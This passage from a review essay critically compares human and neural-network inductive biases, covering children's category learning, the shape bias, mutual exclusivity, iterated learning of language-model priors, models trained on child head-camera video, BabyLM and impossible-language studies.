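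A smaller comparison better isolated the effect of the training objective. It used networks of matching sizes trained on the same captioned photographs with CLIP's objective, SimCLR's (which uses only the photographs) or both. The CLIP networks always predicted people's behavior better than the SimCLR networks, and the networks trained with both objectives did best. But the SimCLR networks separated kinds of object more cleanly, resembled the rule-defining descriptions more closely and used fewer dimensions. Based on the correlations in the table, all three properties should have favored SimCLR, so they can't explain CLIP's advantage. The captions may explain it, since they contain information that the photographs don't.

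A network's score on THINGS odd-one-out choices correlated 0.54 with its score in the learning games, or 0.61 after linear probing. Networks that group things as people do therefore tend to generalise as people do, though far from perfectly. The correlation probably overstates the connection, because the rules in the games came from the same human odd-one-out data. With a separate set of similarity ratings, it was 0.35. Three methods for making networks more human-like did not consistently improve the match with people's choices, and one of them, DreamSim, made it worse.

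### Children and an untrained network

Adults bring decades of experience to such games. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) tested 24 children aged five to seven alongside a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Each child learned six invented categories, with names such as "modi". For each category, they saw six pairs of cartoon-like objects, each pair for six seconds. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs ("These are both modis", or "Only this is a modi"). For the others, the experimenter said only "Look at these!" The children then picked out the modis from twelve new objects.

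Shape, surface pattern or size defined the category. The researchers also varied how easily the children could compare the objects in a pair. A well-matched modi and non-modi differed only in the feature that defined the category, while a poorly matched pair also differed in other ways.

| Category depends on | Pairs | Children, 1 labelled pair | Children, 6 | Network, 1 labelled pair | Network, 6 |
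|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Well matched | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape | Poorly matched | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern | Well matched | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern | Poorly matched | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |
| Size | Well matched | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size | Poorly matched | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Size was hardest for the children, while shape was hardest for the network. Extra labels did not reliably change the children's scores overall, but they usually improved the network's scores unless those were already near the maximum. Poorly matched pairs lowered the children's scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but did not significantly lower their scores on shape. For the network, these pairs mainly stopped extra labels from helping with shape.

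These differences are real, but they may be largely due to what each learner already knew. A six-year-old has seen many thousands of objects and learned thousands of nouns, most of which apply to objects of any size. Qiu and Leong leave pretrained networks to future work, so they compare experienced children with networks that had to learn to see from the same few pictures. Their table therefore doesn't show how networks in general would perform.

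The children and the network were also less closely matched than the design suggests. The network went through its training pairs 200 times and received a signal for whether the two objects in a pair belonged together, even when the pair was unlabelled. The children's score, as the paper describes it, counts how many of the six true modis they picked, so a child who accepted everything would get full marks. The network's score counted both misses and false acceptances. However, accepting too many objects can't explain why the same children did so much worse on size. With 24 children spread over eighteen conditions, each of their percentages is based on about eight children, so the broad contrast between shape and size is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

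### Extending a new word

Children's preference for shape is one of several biases that psychologists have proposed to explain how they learn words so fast. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists others, such as assuming that a word names a whole object rather than a part of it, and argues for testing networks with the experiments psychologists use with children.

Vocabulary seems to drive the preference for shape, since many of the nouns young children learn refer to things with similar shapes. In one study, children who learned more of these nouns between sessions also chose by shape more often, with an average correlation of 0.75. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) ran the equivalent test on small networks as they learned names, and found a correlation of 0.53. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017),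 an agent that learned equal numbers of shape and colour words came to prefer colour. It showed a notable shape bias only when trained on twenty shape words and no colour words.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that early studies may have found a shape bias in networks only because they tested shape against colour. A network that prefers shape to colour could still prefer texture to both.

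This caution applies to *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers photographed toy blocks and taught made-up words to versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o in a prompt. For example, a model might be shown a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked to name a yellow cube, which matches the first in shape and the second in colour. Overall, the models tended to choose by shape, usually more strongly when the examples were photographs than when they were written descriptions. But when the task was to pick the odd one out, Claude relied on shape more with text than with pictures.

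In the written version, the models relied more on shape when it came first in the description, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when colour came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat whatever a speaker mentions first as more important, which would be a sensible inference about people. Wording also affected three-year-olds in a 1992 experiment described in *Word learning and the acquisition of syntactic--semantic overhypotheses* (2018). They applied a new word to objects of the same shape less often when they heard "this is a dax one" than when they heard "this is a dax". The shift makes sense because "dax" acts as an adjective in the first phrase, and English speakers use adjectives for properties such as colour. So in both people and models, a "shape bias" depends partly on how someone introduces the word.

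In a larger comparison, *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested thirty people and five vision-language models on the same pictures. They used an image generator to make 90 objects. Some were ordinary, such as a chair, some were hybrids, such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and some resembled nothing that exists. They then altered each object in up to twenty steps, for example by bending its outline, removing parts or changing its surface. The people and models saw an original with a made-up name and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the altered version could have the same name.

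People and models broadly agreed on which changes mattered. Removing parts, adding parts and deforming the outline lowered the ratings most, while changing the colour or background had little effect. Within single types of change, correlations between a model's ratings and people's ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93. Twenty steps of bending may be a bigger change than twenty steps of recolouring, so the ratings don't measure a shape bias in any absolute sense. This doesn't affect the agreement between models and people, because both judged the same pictures.

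But the models kept using the name for much longer. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the outline, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models stayed between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated altered versions of new objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones. People still call a battered chair a chair, but they seem to have little reason to keep using an unknown object's name once its form has changed. The models' ratings hardly differed between new and familiar objects.

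This generosity may partly reflect a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2-VL, pairs of unrelated objects, it still gave ratings to 6 to 30% of them. They did not run this check on the other four models. All five models are small or superseded. The researchers also checked 100 of the altered pictures by hand and found 18 faulty. Still, people and models in this study agreed on similarity but not on extension.

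### Which object does a new word name?

A child who sees a ball and an unfamiliar gadget, and hears "Where's the dax?", will usually choose the gadget. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. What the child sees and hears doesn't rule out the ball, since "dax" could be another word for it.

Two processes could produce the choice. A learner might have a built-in or learned reluctance to give an object two names. Or it might reason about the speaker, who would probably have said "ball" to mean the ball. Suppose a speaker would call the gadget "dax" one time in five and the ball "dax" one time in fifty. The speaker is then ten times as likely to say "dax" when they mean the gadget, so the learner can favour the gadget without any rule against second names. *Deep daxes* (2020) showed that either process can produce mutual exclusivity in a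 network, by changing the training objective or by having the network reason this way when it chooses. Without either, standard networks tended to link new words to frequent, familiar things instead.

Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, put the question to vision-language models with computer-generated scenes of rooms containing toys and invented objects. The model had to mark where the "dax" was. Its score was

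(new object − familiar object) / (new object + familiar object)

where each term is how often the model gave the new word to an object of that kind, counting only scenes in which it had identified the familiar objects. A score of 1 means that it always chose the new object, and −1 that it always chose a familiar one.

| Model | One familiar object | Two familiar objects |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.47 | 0.05 |
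| F-LMM | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| LISA | 0.03 | −0.42 |
| Sa2VA | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.06 | −0.42 |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.11 | −0.68 |
| *Picking an object at random* | 0 | −0.33 |

The paper does not include the calculation in the last row, which somewhat changes how its results should be interpreted. Thai and colleagues describe the average fall of 0.46 from the first column to the second as a sharp decline in mutual exclusivity. But the score of a model that picked objects at random would fall by 0.33, because there are now two familiar objects to choose from. CogVLM still clearly preferred the new object in the harder scenes, choosing it 53% of the time when chance was 33%. Four of the six models chose it less often than chance in those scenes, so they seem to have preferred familiar objects, as the older networks did.

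Gemini failed to mark any object in nearly 90% of cases, so its scores are little evidence of whether it has the bias. It may have declined to guess at an unfamiliar word, which is a reasonable response. All the models improved when the prompt listed what was in the scene, for instance "a dog, a cat, and a dax". Listing the familiar names makes it much easier to infer which object is the dax, so some of the low scores probably reflect a failure to retrieve those names.

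Models that learn from speech and pictures together have shown the bias more reliably. In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024), a network trained on spoken words and images matched new spoken words to unfamiliar objects, most strongly when it started with some prior visual and language ability. Bilingual children show a weaker bias than children with one language, perhaps because they are used to things having two names. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025) also found a weaker bias, with some exceptions, in networks trained on two languages. They attribute this partly to the bilingual networks' vectors for familiar pictures being less spread out, which made familiar and new things easier to confuse. The weaker bias may therefore have different causes in networks and in children.

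Language models do not seem to learn mutual exclusivity, the tendency to match a new word to a thing not yet named, from text alone, at least not from the amount of language a child hears. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) tested 45 small language models trained only on text and found no mutual exclusivity in any of them. A word that had just appeared became more likely to appear again, which works against choosing the unnamed thing. This effect was weaker in better models but never reversed.

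Vision-language models do show something similar when they have to produce a name themselves. Tür and colleagues also gave their models a picture with a made-up name, among other captioned pictures, and asked them to caption an altered version of it. The models used the new name least for familiar objects and most for wholly new ones. This looks like mutual exclusivity, but it could equally be because "chair" is a very probable word after a picture of a chair.

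### Recovering a prior by iterated learning

In all these tests, a researcher chooses the alternatives in advance. Iterated learning can reveal preferences that nobody thought to list. Each learner sees some data, guesses what produced them, and uses that guess to generate new data for the next learner. As this repeats, the influence of the original data fades, and the new data increasingly reflect what the learners expected.

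A small case shows when this works. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each produces its own signal, *a* or *b*, with probability 0.7 and the other's signal with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, a learner who sees *a* should give A a probability of

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

and one who sees *b* should give it 0.24/0.38, or 0.63.

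Each learner now chooses a hypothesis at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling from the posterior. If the previous learner chose A, the next one chooses A with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.82. If the previous learner chose B, the probability is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.71. In the long run, the share of learners choosing A settles at the solution of *x* = 0.82*x* + 0.71(1 − *x*), which is 0.8, the prior probability of A.

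If each learner instead picks the more probable hypothesis, it picks A after either signal, since 0.90 and 0.63 are both above one-half. The chain moves to A immediately and stays there. A prior of 0.71 or 0.99 would give the same result, so the chain shows which hypothesis the learners favour but not how strongly. If learners ignore their prior and pick the hypothesis that best fits the signal, the chain's behaviour doesn't depend on the prior at all.

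| How each learner decides | Share choosing A, prior 0.8 | Share choosing A, prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from its posterior | 80% | 60% |
| Picks the more probable hypothesis | 100% | 50% |
| Picks the best fit, ignoring the prior | 50% | 50% |

Only the sampling learner reveals its prior.

### GPT-4's priors

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4, an OpenAI model since superseded. To study lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again in a fresh prompt. Twelve of these rounds made a chain, and they ran 100 chains in each experiment. Griffiths and other colleagues had already run chains with people on most of the topics, but there were no human results for three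 possible future events, such as a colony on Mars.

One topic was cause and effect. GPT-4 learned how many of 16 DNA fragments had switched on a gene without a certain protein, and how many of 16 had done so with it. It then estimated two strengths: *w*₀ for everything else that switches the gene on, and *w*₁ for the protein. If either can work independently, the gene comes on with probability

1 − (1 − *w*₀)(1 − *w*₁)

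when the protein is present. These estimates supplied the data for the next round. The distribution at the end looked much like the one from people, both for proteins that switch a gene on and for proteins that prevent it.

In the coin experiment, GPT-4 saw the result of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in a hundred. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, as they had with people. Another set of experiments covered six everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film earnings, film lengths, poem lengths, cake baking times and pharaohs' reigns. GPT-4's most common values matched people's for all six, but the full distributions sometimes differed. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate.

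Zhu and Griffiths judged all these resemblances by eye, because the human results were available only as published charts. They checked the causal experiment more rigorously by asking GPT-4 for a separate set of causal judgements and testing whether the recovered prior helped to predict them. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the recovered prior correlated 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For preventive proteins the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered prior was therefore at best modestly better than the flat prior at predicting GPT-4's judgements.

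### The objection that models do not sample

The method assumes that a language model samples from its posterior. Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 1, so each word was a random draw from the model's probabilities. But if the model gives one answer a probability of 99%, nearly all the draws will be the same.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows what would happen in the coin experiment if a model just repeated the proportion it saw. After seeing seven heads in ten flips, such a model would predict seventy in a hundred. The next ten flips, simulated at that rate, might give eight heads, or five. The proportion keeps changing in this way until a run happens to produce ten heads or none. From then on the model predicts all heads or all tails, and every later run matches that prediction. The final results therefore cluster at the two extremes even though the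 model has no prior expectations about coins. The proportion neither rises nor falls on average, so chains that start with three heads in ten will end at all heads 30% of the time.

Starting the chains at different points can distinguish the two kinds of learner, because the starting point eventually stops mattering for a learner that samples but not for one that repeats the proportion. Cui and Yu ran this test on six models from 2024. GPT-4o mini depended on the starting point almost exactly as the calculation predicts. GPT-4o ended at all heads wherever it started, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck there. A small Gemma model did the reverse. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around half heads from any starting point, as expected of a learner whose prior is that most coins are fair. Llama 3.1 70B settled towards tails.

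None of the six models clearly reproduced the two-peaked prior reported for GPT-4. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the earlier result could still be genuine, but it no longer counts as evidence of a prior. Sorting the original chains' final values by starting point (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) would help settle this. The same doubt applies to the human chains, because chains of people who just report the proportion they saw would also drift to the extremes.

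The lifespan result holds up better. Based only on his current age, the best guess for the lifespan of a 40-year-old man is 40, because the shorter his life, the more likely one is to meet him at exactly that age. None of the six models answered this way, and all of them settled on similar distributions from different starting ages, so their answers must also have depended on some prior expectation about lifespans.

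It is less certain that the chain recovers the whole of that expectation. In the worked case above, a learner that always picks the more probable hypothesis also ends at A from any starting point, so it passes the test without revealing its prior. Similarly, a model that predicted a lifespan of 78 for every young man would give stable results, but they would reveal almost nothing about the probability it assigns to men dying at 50. The centre of GPT-4's distribution for lifespans is therefore more credible than its spread. The experiments on other everyday quantities used the same kind of question, so their results may hold up in the same way, but Cui and Yu did not repeat those experiments or the causal one.

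The check is more necessary for later models because they often give very concentrated answers, as they did in the CogGym number game and on the puzzles with several solutions. A chain built from such answers could easily look like evidence of a strong prior.

When researchers can read a model's probabilities, they don't have to rely on its answers. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The researchers repeatedly hid a random word in a sentence and replaced it with a draw from BERT's probabilities for the gap. After thousands of rounds, the sentences reflected BERT's prior, the probabilities it assigns to English sentences. The frequency ranks of words correlated 0.75 with those in its training text, though nouns were slightly too common and verbs and prepositions too rare.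 Some sentences struck people as odd, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." BERT's human-like prior is mostly a copy of human text, and its departures from that text are more informative about the model.

Chains can also include both people and models. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs of players learned made-up words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes, then used them to tell each other which picture to choose. Each new word a player produced replaced the old one, so the language gradually came to suit its users. The study compared fifteen pairs of people, fifteen pairs of a person and Llama 3 70B, and pairs of Llama models. All three kinds of pair developed languages that worked. The Llama pairs' languages varied less and more often used one word for several meanings, while the mixed pairs' languages were closer to those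 of people.

The difference may come from the test conditions rather than a preference about language. People had to remember the words, whereas Llama had the vocabulary in its prompt throughout, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues set it to always give its most probable answer. People might also shape the language differently if they could consult the word list.

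## Experiments that control the training data

Researchers can seldom tell whether a bias in a finished language model comes from its data or its design, because developers rarely publish the training text and few researchers could afford to retrain such a model with a single change. They can, however, train small networks from scratch. In some experiments, such as the one with restyled images, they keep the network the same and change its data. In others, they train a generic network on roughly what a child sees and hears.

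Training a network on a child's experience bears on an old dispute in psychology about whether children start with assumptions about objects and words. Some psychologists think they must, because experience alone could not teach them so much so quickly. Others think general learning is enough. If a network without the assumptions acquires an ability from a child's experience, the ability does not require them, although children may still rely on them. A failure is weaker evidence that the assumptions are needed, because the network may learn less well than a child or the recording may leave out something the child had.

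### One child's video

Much of this work uses SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children, usually for an hour or two a week, between the ages of about six months and two and a half years. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) trained vision networks on the frames alone, with no labels or speech. The best method trained a network to match differently cropped and recoloured copies of each frame. Orhan and Lake then froze the network and tested its vectors on nine tasks, such as naming and outlining objects, usually by fitting a simple readout. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the same network's score after training on all of ImageNet.

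| Training pictures | Relative score |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, all | 100% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| ImageNet, one-tenth | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| None | 18.6% |

Most of the standard errors are between six and eight points, so only the large differences are informative. The network scored far higher after training on a child's video than before training, and about as high as it did after training on a tenth of ImageNet. It scored about as well when trained on adults' video, so these tests show no special advantage in a child's view of the world.

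Some human-like structure appeared without labels, as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing formed separate groups in the network's vectors. But these vectors depended more on the background than those of the network trained on all of ImageNet, whereas infants can pick out objects from their surroundings within the first year. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suspect that a network has to see objects against many backgrounds to overcome this. They also trained networks to fill in the lower half of a picture. These networks usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but could not draw plausible legs on a dog.

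The title's claim about inductive biases needs some qualification, because the training method builds in a bias. Cropping and recolouring the frames teaches a network that an object's exact colour and position matter little. Hermann and colleagues found that such choices strongly affect whether a network follows shape or texture. But the results may also underestimate what a child's full experience could teach, because the three children's recordings add up to only about 40 days of waking life.

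Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added speech to study word learning in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network, CVCL, on 61 hours of child S's video, about 1% of the child's waking hours over the period, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. CVCL learned to match frames with the utterances that accompanied them, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. In the test, it received a word and chose among four pictures. One version used frames from the same child's recordings and covered 22 concepts. The other used pictures of unfamiliar objects on a white background and covered 64 concepts.

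| Network | Child's own surroundings | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL, speech and frames paired at random | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL, untrained vision | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labels | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| *Guessing* | 25% | 25% |

Pairing words and frames at random reduced CVCL's score to about chance, so it must have learned from which words and sights occurred together. Its score on familiar surroundings is close to CLIP's, although CLIP trained on far more data. That comparison favors CVCL, which had trained on footage of the same home, and some frames may fit more than one of the 22 concepts. On new objects, CVCL scored 65 points below CLIP. It had learned much more about this child's ball and crib than about balls and cribs in general. CVCL also had few examples of some words, since "ball" occurred 481 times in the training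 speech but "kayak" only three times. It wrongly linked "hand" to sand, because the adults mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing in sand.

CVCL got this far without a built-in shape bias or mutual exclusivity. Vong and colleagues conclude that neither is essential to begin learning words, but they did not test whether CVCL had acquired either bias during training. *Objects Before Words* (2026) presents a network with a different built-in bias, one that some psychologists consider fundamental. The network is built to treat a scene as a set of objects that persist over time. It scored 2.6 points higher than CVCL on a 15-concept version of the familiar-surroundings test, a modest gain.

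### More children and more hours

A result from one child's recordings might depend on that child's home. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) therefore transcribed about 500 hours of SAYCam automatically and trained separate networks for each of the three children. The networks learned some words from each child's recordings. Changing the language part of the network made only a modest difference, and Vong and Lake suggest that the recordings mattered more.

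The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected more broadly that networks trained so differently from children cannot support conclusions about them. CVCL, for instance, saw its still frames many times, whereas a child experiences each moment once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses part of this objection. Its network went through the recordings once, in chronological order, and still learned links between words and objects.

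The largest test so far is less encouraging. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on BabyView, 863 hours of head-camera video from a project with 31 children. They trained one by CLIP's method and the other to generate text about pictures. Both performed near chance on a new test of about 3,700 questions covering nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. When they trained the same two designs on a similar quantity of captioned pictures, both approached the performance of standard CLIP.

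Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the words match the pictures. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance fit its frame, then compared the distribution of scores for the real pairs with the distribution for random pairs. On their scale, 0 means that the two distributions don't differ. Captioned pictures scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.01. CLIP might miss the connection between a blurry frame and a remark such as "look at that", but a model built for video gave a similar contrast, 0.97 for captions and 0.06 for BabyView. The datasets also differed in image quality and sentence length, so weak matching may not explain the whole failure.

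These results can be reconciled with CVCL's, because CVCL did well only on scenes from the home in its training data, and its score on new objects was less than ten points above chance. A generic network can evidently learn which words go with which familiar sights from a small part of one child's life. But networks trained on head-camera video still do badly at applying those words to new examples, which children do readily.

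### Views from several sides

A child also receives information that separate still frames lack. Moving around a chair shows it from several sides, and two eyes give a sense of depth. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an early study of the head-camera recordings, used time as a training signal. Its networks learned to give similar vectors to frames from the same stretch of video, which produced better representations than existing methods.

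*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested a stronger training signal using VGGT, a network trained on sets of pictures that show the same scene from different places. VGGT learned to predict where the camera had been, how far away each point was, and how confident it was in each distance. Its designers built in no geometry or notion of an object.

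Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were invented shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials. VGGT had no training on the task. The researchers gave it the pictures in pairs and counted the picture whose pairs produced the least confidence as its choice. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0, people 78.9 and DINOv2, which learned from single images, 28.5. The gap between VGGT and people was not statistically significant.

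VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so its advantage must come from what follows, which includes extra layers and the ability to process two pictures together as well as the training signal. The scoring also differed. DINOv2 has no comparable confidence measure, so the researchers used the cosine similarity of its vectors. Learning from several views seems to help a great deal with three-dimensional shape, but it does not guarantee human-level results on its own, since three other networks trained on multiple views did not reach human accuracy.

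Many of the trials that were hard for people were also hard for VGGT. People were right 63% of the time on the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% where it was most confident. They took longer, about 4.2 seconds rather than 3.2, on trials where VGGT's answer settled in a later layer. The correlations were high (0.83 for accuracy and 0.80 for response time), but the researchers calculated them from averages over groups of trials, which removes much of the noise. Once they controlled for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between layer and response time was only 0.16. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that harder trials may simply require more processing from any system. People solve them partly by moving their eyes, and VGGT has no equivalent.

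They interpret the results as support for the view that perception can develop from general learning. VGGT shows that this task doesn't require built-in knowledge of objects. But it learned from large datasets that supplied depth directly, whereas a child has to work out depth from two eyes and movement. Training a network on that kind of experience, in the amount a child gets, would be a fairer test of whether children could manage without the built-in knowledge.

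### Language models on a child's ration of words

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to estimates cited by Vong and colleagues, while large language models train on trillions. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to build the best language model they can with far less text. The challenge's two main tracks allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). At 7 million words a year, a child would take about fourteen years to hear 100 million.

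Only part of the text resembles the language children encounter. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which extends the project to other languages, puts the developmentally plausible share of the first collections at 39%. Speech to children may not be especially useful as training data. The same paper cites a study in which training on it did not consistently improve models' grammar in English, French or German.

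Researchers often test a model's grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, checking whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. For example, it should prefer "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" to "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" Few children hear anyone explain why the second is wrong, so the contrast is a good test of generalisation. BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs published in 2020, showed that the models of the time were reliable on agreement, as in "the dogs bark", but struggled with restrictions on where in a sentence a question word can come from.

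The organisers of the first BabyLM round, which used small training sets, reported that the winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words. They also reported that presenting the text in order of difficulty mostly did not help. After the second round, they found that performance rose strongly with the amount of computation. Limiting the number of words therefore does not make the learning childlike, because a model can read the same words many times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the main tracks now allow only ten passes through the text but still do not limit computation. The 2025 round also ranked models separately on human-likeness and on language tasks. The language-task winner in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, using a method that adapted which words to hide during training. *BabyLM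 Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces that the 2026 round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

A model that scores well on sentence pairs may still detect a grammatical property without using it to generalise. In 2020, Alex Warstadt and colleagues trained models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then taught them to sort sentences using examples that fitted either of two rules. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contained "the". The models learned to represent the grammatical properties from little text but needed far more before they generalised by the grammatical rules rather than the superficial ones. Only a model trained on about 30 billion words did so with some regularity.

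English questions show the same problem. "The boy is tall" becomes "Is the boy tall?", which fits two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The boy who is laughing can swim". Children consistently follow the structure of the sentence and ask "Can the boy who is laughing swim?" In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on speech to children. Both predicted ordinary child-directed speech well, but they lacked the children's inductive bias and generalised more as if they had learned to move the first auxiliary.

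### Impossible languages

Researchers also test for human-like biases by training networks on languages that people supposedly could not learn. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks patterns that all known human languages seem to follow. For example, no known language forms the negative by placing a marker after every third word. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, which would mean the models lack whatever bias limits human languages.

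Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI design, from scratch on English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions shuffled the words, others reversed them, and others placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The researchers measured learning mainly by perplexity, which is the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between at each step. GPT-2 learned English more readily than the altered versions. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2, with a final loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 for English, 1.63 for a version with an artificial rule for negation and 1.81 for reversed English. Each figure comes from a single network, so the paper cannot show how much the results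 vary by chance.

Part of the difference comes from the data rather than the learner. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, and if the order is random, even a perfect predictor can't predict it. That alone could multiply perplexity by up to about 4.5. Reversal adds no such randomness, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities whether each is conditioned on the words before it or the words after it. A perfect predictor would therefore do just as well on reversed English, so if GPT-2 does worse, it must have a bias of its own.

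That bias is not obviously human. Children learn Japanese without difficulty, though it puts verbs after their objects and relative clauses before their nouns, so its order is in some respects the mirror image of English. A more general test is whether a network learns all real languages more easily than all impossible ones. Two studies in 2025 tried this and reached different conclusions.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that each real language scored much like its impossible variants, and that real and impossible languages did not clearly separate into two groups. It concludes that language models do not share the human learning biases behind the division between possible and impossible languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found a partial division. GPT-2 usually had lower perplexity on a real language than on its impossible variants, though the difference was sometimes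 not significant, especially late in training. Across languages, perplexity separated the two groups with a score of 0.75, where 1 would be a clean division. Within noun phrases such as "these three red books", the model also tended to favour word orders that occur in real languages over those that do not.

Comparing perplexity across languages is a harsh test, because perplexity also depends on a language's vocabulary and word endings and on how repetitive the training text is. A real language with many word endings could score worse than scrambled English for reasons unrelated to learnability. The lack of a clean division between real and scrambled languages is therefore weaker evidence against a human-like bias than it seems. The small differences between a language and its own variants are harder to dismiss.

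*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that if a network easily learns even some languages that people cannot, its biases are not human, regardless of how it does on the others. This is a sound argument against the claim that networks and people have identical biases, but few researchers make that claim. The argument also assumes that people cannot learn these languages. Linguists infer this largely from the fact that no such languages exist, but that could have other causes, such as the need to communicate efficiently.

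On balance, the results suggest that GPT-2 learns text more easily when nearby words predict one another. In the experiments by Kallini and colleagues, shuffling words within a short stretch harmed learning less than shuffling them across a whole sentence. The rule that counted words from the verb, which leaves most neighbouring words in place, did even less harm, although counting is a standard example of something no grammar does. People also find sentences easier when related words are close together, so networks and people may share this bias. But it does not reproduce the more specific limits on human grammar, and it would not lead a learner to the right auxiliary in "The boy who is laughing can swim".

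### Installing a bias before any English

Researchers can try to give a network the right preferences in advance if a child-sized amount of text does not supply them. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from a Bayesian model with an explicit prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings built from a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of AB", which allows AB, ABAB and so on. The prior favours languages that need fewer operations.

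They transferred this preference to a network by meta-learning, or training it to learn:

1. Draw a language at random from the prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from the language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have made fewer errors.

After 25,000 rounds, the network had starting weights from which it could learn this kind of language quickly. McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 artificial languages left out of the training. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network of the same design. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian model.

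That speed made it possible to train the network on 8.5 million words of speech to children, far too much for the Bayesian model. With all the text, the installed bias lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when text was scarce, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 in a small network trained on 1/32 of the data. As the researchers expected, the bias helped grammar most clearly in sentences with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". When those sentences were excluded from one set of sentence pairs, the two kinds of network scored 73.3% and 73.2%.

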